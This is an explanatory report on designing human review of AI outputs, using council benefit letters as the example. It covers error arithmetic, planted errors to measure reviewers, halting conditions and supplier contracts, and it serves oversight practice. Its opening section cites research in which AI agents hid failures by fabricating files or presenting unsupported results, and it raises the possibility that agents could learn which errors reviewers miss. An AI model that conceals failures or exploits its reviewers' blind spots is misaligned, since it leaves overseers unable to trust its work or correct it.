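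A rough calculation shows why approvals would make poor training data. Suppose one agent action in every 100 is dangerous, so that 10,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. If reviewers refuse 3 per cent of all requests, as Claude Code's users do, they refuse 300. If they catch only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous actions, as the testers did, they refuse about 14 of them and approve the other 86. Dangerous actions then make up 86 of the 9,700 approved, or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before review, so an approval would give the developer almost no information about safety.

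A refusal would be more informative, since nearly 5 per cent of the refused actions are dangerous. But the agent would learn about something else, such as the user's taste in code, from the other 95 per cent. The calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size, because it combines figures from two different groups and the 1 per cent is an assumption.

Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could learn which failures its reviewer is unlikely to notice. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. That research shows that agents can hide failures from people, but not that they learned to do so from training on careless approvals.

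They also expect human feedback to become less useful for correction and developers to rely more on feedback from other models. This reliance could also weaken the loop, because fewer careless approvals would reach the training data. But the models giving the feedback might have learned from earlier human approvals.

### Weak review is not an argument for labelling

The five tests check whether a reviewer is in a position to stop errors, while the experiments measure whether people catch them. The position is necessary for oversight, whatever the experiments find, because nobody can stop a wrong letter without seeing it in time and having the power to hold it back. But the experiments show that it isn't sufficient, since many people in a similar position approve the error anyway. A council should therefore be able to say how many errors its officers catch, as well as who those officers are.

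A labelling company might use these results to revive its claim, arguing that labelling is a more serious form of oversight than review because reviewers catch so few errors, while good labels prevent errors before anyone has to look for them. Labelling may well be the better way to spend money. Suppose better labels reduce a model's wrong letters from 1,000 to 600, and an officer who reads every letter catches only 13.6 per cent of the remaining errors. The labels would then prevent 400 errors, and the officer would stop about 82.

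But about 518 claimants would still receive a wrong letter. The council can ask the officer why she let each letter through, and can give her more time, better information or different work. It can't ask the labellers anything comparable, because they never saw the letters. Better labels may even make the officer's job harder, if Bainbridge was right. An officer who finds two errors a year instead of one every morning has less reason to keep looking, and may stop expecting any.

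## How should a review process be designed once labelling and oversight are kept apart?

A council that buys better training labels should get fewer wrong letters, but it still has to decide who reads the letters and what happens when one is wrong. The design is easiest to get right if it starts from the outputs and works back to the people:

1. List the outputs and the release point of each.
2. Rank them by how much harm an error would do and how far the council could undo it.
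3. Choose a kind of review for each output.
4. Appoint reviewers who have the competence, time and authority to do it.
5. Give them the source material.
6. Record what they saw, decided and changed.
7. Send corrections to training as a separate flow, with its own quality checks.
8. Set the conditions for halting the system.

A council that starts by appointing reviewers may find that it has given them letters that have already gone out.

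### Matching the review to the output

A housing benefit service might use a model for its website chatbot, letters that confirm a change of address, letters that reduce a benefit, and instructions that change the payment. A chatbot's answer takes effect when the tenant reads it, a letter when the council sends it, and a payment instruction when the payment system runs. The letter reducing a benefit and the matching payment instruction need separate lines on the list because an officer may still be able to stop the payment after the letter has gone.

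The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) offers a scale for the ranking. A team scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores. A likelihood below 5 per cent scores 1, one between 5 and 20 per cent scores 2, and one above 80 per cent scores 5.

The risk score depends heavily on what the team counts as the event. If 5 per cent of letters are wrong, an error in a particular letter scores 2 for likelihood, but at least one error in a day's 1,000 letters is practically certain and scores 5. With an impact of 4, the total is 8 for the single letter and 20 for the day's letters. Scoring single letters also exaggerates small improvements. If a supplier cut the error rate to 4 per cent, the score would halve from 8 to 4, but 40 wrong letters a day would still go out. The council should therefore score a day's or a month's letters together.

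It should also ask how much of the harm it could undo. A second letter will usually correct a wrong address. A tenant who falls behind on her rent because of a wrong reduction can get the money back later, but if she has lost her flat, she may not get it back.

The ranking then suggests the kind of review:

- **Every item before release** suits outputs that could do serious harm and can wait for a person, such as letters that reduce a benefit.
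- **Selected items before release** suits outputs whose errors cluster in cases that the software can recognise, such as claims with irregular earnings.
- **Live monitoring** suits outputs that cannot wait, such as chatbot answers. Someone watches the service and can switch it off.
- **Later audit** suits outputs that do little harm and are easy to correct, such as address confirmations.

A council that uses a rule to select letters for review should also read a few of the others, chosen at random, to find out what the rule misses.

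### Appointing and equipping reviewers

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI systems, says reviewers should have suitable qualifications, training and a manageable caseload. They should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions should state who they report to.

Whether a caseload is manageable depends partly on how much time reviewers have for each item. If an officer can read attentively for five hours a day and a letter takes three minutes, she can review 100 letters a day. The council would need ten officers to review 1,000 letters a day. With only four, each letter would get 72 seconds, even if the procedure requires careful checking.

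The ICO's *Task 5*, guidance on preparing staff to use an AI system, recommends training on automation bias and its opposite, distrust of the system. An officer who distrusts the system may spoil a correct letter.

Authority means that the officer can hold a letter without asking a manager first, and that nobody counts held letters against her in her appraisal.

The officer also needs the payslips, the earlier award and the benefit rules, preferably on the same screen as the letter. A summary of the payslips written by the same model is a poor substitute, since it may repeat the mistake she is looking for. State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) calls for AI systems that give clear citations and traceable sources. Its advice to reviewers of low-risk internal work is to concentrate on names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and conclusions. Most of that list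 would suit a benefits letter too, but an officer who checks only what the letter contains won't notice if it leaves out the right to appeal. The council's own checklist should therefore list what every letter must include.

### Records and corrections

The ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. That is necessary, but if an officer approves 970 letters and changes 30, the log contains nothing about the 970 she approved. A fuller record would show which version of each letter she saw, which documents she opened, what she decided, what she changed and when.

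The version matters because someone may edit a letter after she has approved it. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion piece, argues that approval has to stay attached to whatever the organisation uses. Software can enforce this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the approved text and blocking any text whose fingerprint differs from being sent.

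The officer's corrected letter goes to the claimant, and a copy may go into a queue for training. A correction that is right for one claimant can be a bad example for the model. Before the provider trains on the copy, someone should therefore check whether the documents the model received supported the change, whether the officer applied the rule correctly, and whether the council may lawfully reuse the claimant's information. Before the retrained model drafts anything for a claimant, the provider should also test it on letters kept out of the training data.

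The ICO asks for controls of this kind so that reviewers' mistakes don't spread into the system's later decisions. It expects providers and deployers to keep their human review processes separate, and organisations to be able to re-examine decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Honest mistakes can also make this necessary. If an officer has misread the overtime rule for a month, the council has to find the letters she approved and write to those claimants, and the provider has to remove her corrections from the training queue. Both jobs are much easier if each correction includes a reference to the review that produced it.

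### When to halt the system

Before anything goes wrong, the council should decide what would make it stop using the model, because managers who have come to depend on it will be reluctant to switch it off. The ICO expects a documented accuracy target and error tolerance. It also suggests arranging a fallback, such as manual work, and agreeing how long it will last while developers fix the fault. The UK Government toolkit calls a clear response plan an important but often overlooked option.

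For the benefits service, one condition might be an estimated rate of wrong letters above the tolerance. Another might be a single fault that affects many claimants, even if the overall rate looks acceptable. A third should be that reviewers start catching far fewer errors than the council assumed when it approved the system, because the council would then have lost part of the protection it was relying on, even if the model hadn't changed.

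Somebody must have the authority to halt the system without calling a meeting, and be able to stop one kind of output while leaving the rest running. The council should also test these controls. The advice on AI agents in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the British public sector, includes checks that human override and intervention work properly. An officer can press the stop button at a quiet time and see whether the letters stay in the queue. The council can fall back on manual work only if enough staff can still calculate an award and write the letter themselves.

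### A thousand letters a day

In an illustrative example of how the choices affect claimants, a model drafts 1,000 letters a day, and 5 per cent are materially wrong, meaning the error could change what a claimant receives or does. Reviewing a letter takes three minutes. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in the letters they review and, for simplicity, are assumed to introduce none.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Errors stopped | Wrong letters sent |
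|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 0 | 50 |
| Review of a random 5% | 2.5 hours | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| Review of the 20% of letters that contain 70% of the errors | 10 hours | 21 | 29 |
| Review of every letter | 50 hours | 30 | 20 |
| Better labels (4% wrong), no review | None | 0 | 40 |
| Better labels, review of every letter | 50 hours | 24 | 16 |

The same formula gives every row:

wrong letters sent = N × e × (1 − s × c)

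The number of wrong letters that the reviewer doesn't catch before release is N × e × (1 − s × c), where N is the number of letters, e is the share the model gets wrong, s is the share of those wrong letters that the reviewer sees before release, and c is the share she catches of the wrong letters she sees. For the selected letters, this is 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 29.

Labelling changes e, while review changes s and c. If nobody reads the letters, s is zero, however many hours the labellers spent reducing the error rate to 4 per cent. A council that counted labelling hours as review hours would be treating work that changes e as if it changed s or c.

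Labelling and oversight can still reinforce or undermine each other. The labelling round prevents ten wrong letters a day if there is no review, but only four if officers read everything, because they would have caught the other six. If officers relax as errors become rarer and catch 50 per cent instead of 60, then 40 × 0.5 = 20 wrong letters go out each day, the same number as before the council paid for better labels.

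If another labelling round cut the error rate to 2 per cent, the unreviewed letters would contain 20 errors, the same number that remain after full review at a 5 per cent error rate. Skipping review would save the council 50 hours of work a day. But the council would have to confirm that the rate had fallen, which requires someone who understands benefits to read real letters.

The random sample helps here because it lets the council estimate the error rate across all its letters, though it stops only one or two errors a day and so protects few people. Small improvements are still hard to confirm. If readers catch 60 per cent of errors, a fall in the true rate from 5 to 4 per cent appears as a fall from 3 to 2.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, the council would need about 11,500 letters from before the labelling round and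 as many from after it. Reviewing each set would take about 230 working days at 50 letters a day, or about 12 with full review.

Checking only selected letters makes the best use of officers' time. Officers take 10 hours to check the 200 selected letters and find 21 errors, or one every 29 minutes. They would take 40 hours to check the other 800 and find nine, or one about every four and a half hours. Whether finding those nine is worth the time depends on what the letters do, and for reminders about missing forms it probably isn't. If the unchecked letters reduce benefits in Britain, the council would also need the safeguards that the ICO's draft guidance requires for solely automated decisions.

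Selection also limits the damage if reviewers introduce errors. Officers who read every letter would add as many errors as they corrected if they spoiled just over 3 per cent of the 950 correct letters. Officers who read only the selected letters would have to spoil nearly 13 per cent of the 165 correct ones before that happened.

### Measuring the reviewers

The 60 per cent catch rate in the example is an assumption, but a real council can estimate its own rate by planting errors. A specialist who isn't a reviewer adds errors to correct letters, for instance by treating one month's overtime as permanent or moving a deadline. The software puts two of these letters a day into the ordinary queue and withdraws each one after the officer's decision, so none can reach a claimant. After 20 working days, the council has 40 results.

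If officers catch 24 of the 40, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 74 per cent. With full review at the original error rate, 13 to 28 wrong letters a day would get past review. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points either side would take some 370 planted errors. Estimates for individual officers are even less precise. An officer who catches five of her eight planted errors could have a true rate of about 31 to 86 per cent, so the council shouldn't discipline or reward anyone on that evidence.

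Planted errors can also mislead if they are easier to spot than real ones, or if officers learn to recognise them. The council can reduce this problem by copying the kinds of errors found through claimants' complaints and later audits. It should tell officers that it plants errors, but not where. The ICO lists a related option, "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

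A high catch rate isn't enough by itself, because an officer could catch every error by stopping every letter. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Signal-detection theory combines the two kinds of result in one measure:

d′ = z(share of wrong letters stopped) − z(share of correct letters stopped)

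Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. An officer who stops 60 per cent of wrong letters and 1 per cent of correct ones has a d′ of about 2.6. A colleague who stops 80 per cent of wrong letters and 15 per cent of correct ones has a d′ of about 1.9. The colleague catches more errors but is worse at telling correct letters from wrong ones. She would hold up about 140 correct letters a day. The council might still prefer her for benefit reductions if a second officer could release those letters quickly.

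**Override rates** take very little effort to collect. In the example, officers who catch 60 per cent of errors and make no mistakes of their own change 3 per cent of letters. If the override rate falls to 2.4 per cent, the model's error rate may have fallen from 5 to 4 per cent, or the officers' catch rate may have fallen from 60 to 48 per cent. Planted errors help to distinguish these explanations, because better labels shouldn't change how many planted errors officers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching whether disagreement declines over time or as the agent's work becomes more complex.

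Review times can show that nobody is reading. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or if they take no longer when the work becomes more complex. But an experienced officer may be quick because she knows where errors tend to be, and a long review may include time when the letter was open but the officer was on the telephone.

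**Independent second reads** make it possible to estimate how many errors both readers missed. Two officers read the same letters without seeing each other's decisions. If each finds 30 errors and 18 are the same, the second officer has found 60 per cent of the first officer's errors. Her overall catch rate is therefore probably about 60 per cent, which puts the total at about 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together they have found 42 and missed about eight. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

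The method assumes that the officers miss errors independently. If both have learned the same wrong rule, they will tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. With an overlap of 25 instead of 18, the estimated total is 36. Together the officers have found 35 errors, so they seem to have missed one, when they have actually missed 15. High agreement between officers is an unreliable guide, as it is between labellers.

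Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data for performance evaluation. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. An officer who knows that her manager wants reviews to last three minutes can simply wait until the time has passed. Using these figures to judge the process is therefore safer than using them to rank staff.

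### Ways to support reviewers

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list measures that might help people oversee AI agents. They draw most of the measures from earlier research and mark a few as their own proposals, but they tested none themselves. Many would also suit people who review letters, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Measure | How the council might use it | Evidence |
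|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement first | The officer enters her own figure before she sees the model's | Researchers have tested related designs; users may dislike them |
| Batching | The officer sees the letter, calculation and payment instruction for one claim together | Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work but report no result on errors caught |
| Breaks and rotation | Officers switch between reviewing drafts and writing letters unaided | Indirect: Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
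| Separation of roles | The reviewer has no target for letters sent | An argument about incentives, with no reported test |
| Planted errors | A missed error leads to a break or retraining | Researchers have used them to measure reviewers; no reported test of the follow-up |
| Tracking requests for evidence | The software records whether the officer opens the payslips when more is at stake | A new proposal, so far untested |

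Recording a judgement before seeing the model's output has the best support. It addresses anchoring directly, and the record is useful for later audits. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge initial evidence that people may like systems that reduce over-reliance less. Reviews also take longer. If calculating an award before seeing the model's figure increases a review from three minutes to five, reading all 1,000 letters takes 83 hours a day instead of 50. The council could reserve the measure for the 200 selected letters, which would then take about 17 hours in total. The measure also suits some parts of a letter better than others, because an officer can write down a benefit figure in advance but hardly the whole letter.

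Batching is more useful when the items in a batch are related. In the inventory, an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes for review at once. An officer who sees everything about one claim can notice that the letter and the payment instruction disagree, which she couldn't do with a batch of unrelated letters.

Rotation is useful even if it doesn't relieve fatigue. If officers regularly write some letters without the model, they stay in practice, and the council gets an up-to-date error rate for its own staff to compare with the model's.

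Separating the roles removes the conflict between checking letters and meeting a target for the number sent, so the argument for it is strong even without an experiment. But a small team may struggle to separate them, and a reviewer who never deals with claimants may know less about their circumstances.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, role separation, planted errors and audits remain effective even when an overseer's judgement deteriorates, because they don't depend on that judgement. A compulsory break does happen whether or not an officer realises that she is tired, but it still has to be shown that the break makes her catch more errors.

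Faas and colleagues ran a small trial of six interface changes in their tutors' real work. The tutors valued the sense of community they got from a feature for sharing findings, but the study didn't measure whether any of the changes helped them find errors. The tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered, so the researchers concluded that an interface can't make up for a missing connection between a reviewer's intervention and what the system does next. The council therefore has a reason to tell officers what happened to their corrections, including the ones the provider decided not to use.

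### What public bodies tell their staff

In March 2026, a member of the British Parliament asked what guidance civil servants had on using generative AI for policy advice and official correspondence. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister mentioned the AI Knowledge Hub, which the government launched in May 2025. Under the hub's short version of the UK Government's principles, a person has to confirm any high-risk decision that AI has helped to shape, and anyone using the service needs a way to flag a problem so that a member of staff can look at it.

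The principles come from the *AI Playbook*, which the UK Government (2025) published for departments and other public bodies. Its fourth principle is meaningful human control "at the right stages". When a service such as a chatbot must answer too quickly for anyone to review the answer first, the Playbook requires human control at other stages of development and deployment. It also calls for full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool and a way for users to report problems.

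The principle fits the procedure above quite well. A person validates high-risk decisions, while fast outputs get testing, monitoring and a route for complaints. The principle doesn't include a method for calculating a caseload or measuring whether reviewers catch errors, so a council would have to add both.

Government Communications, the profession responsible for official publicity, has a more specific policy of not using generative AI to deliver communications to the public without human oversight. For content that does not change after publication, such as press releases, posters and direct mail, oversight is part of both production and review. This is similar to the letters example, except that each of the 1,000 individual benefit letters needs its own careful review, while a leaflet sent to every household needs only one.

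The State of Oregon's instruction, issued in June 2026, requires a proposal to use AI to specify what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Before the output is released, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that she is responsible for it and accepts the blame if it is wrong.

Oregon is less strict about evidence, asking for a review log only where one seems appropriate and often accepting an existing approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket. For repetitive processes such as AI-assisted text recognition, checking a sample may be enough. Sampling is reasonable for scanned forms that staff can correct later. But if a letter reduces someone's benefits, a closed ticket wouldn't show whether the officer had looked at a payslip. Oregon does require more detailed review rules and safeguards for higher-risk uses.

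### Questions for a supplier

For services that can't wait for a person, the Playbook calls for human control at other stages of "development and deployment". A benefits letter can wait, so this alternative doesn't apply to it. A supplier could still cite the wording to present labelling as oversight, because labellers work during development, but the controls the Playbook then describes are testing, live checks and user reports.

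A buyer can find out what a supplier is offering by choosing one letter from a trial run and asking about it:

- Who saw this letter before it went out, and when?
- What else did they have in front of them?
- What could they change, and what would have happened to the letter if they had done nothing?
- Is the version they approved the one the claimant received?
- Who gave them the job of checking it, and who do they answer to if it is wrong?
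- How many planted errors did they catch last month, and out of how many?
- What happens to their corrections after the letter has gone?

A labelling company would not answer any of the questions by saying that 5,000 trained annotators evaluate its model's responses and agree with one another 95 per cent of the time. That claim may be true, and it may be a good reason to buy the model.

A supplier could also reply that nobody at the company sees the letters and that the council's own officers must check them. This is a good answer, because the council then knows to budget for up to 50 hours of review a day. The council should be careful with the answer "our staff review outputs", which could mean that staff audit a sample of last month's letters or that they read each letter before release. If they read each letter before release, the council should ask for their qualifications and check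 that they can see the claim file.

A council that outsources the review still needs to check it. The ICO expects an organisation to make sure that a third party carries out reviews at the right stages and as directed. The contract should therefore let the council plant its own errors and see the results. The UK Government Playbook says that public bodies can also write contracts that require suppliers to disclose the information in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the official format for publishing details of algorithmic tools.

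Labelling and review should have separate lines in the contract, each with its own price and measure of success. Labelling could be measured by the model's error rate on letters it hasn't seen before, and review by the share of planted errors that reviewers stop before release. If the supplier charges one monthly fee for "human-in-the-loop quality assurance", the council can't tell whether it is paying for people to check letters before they go out or to rank sample letters for training.
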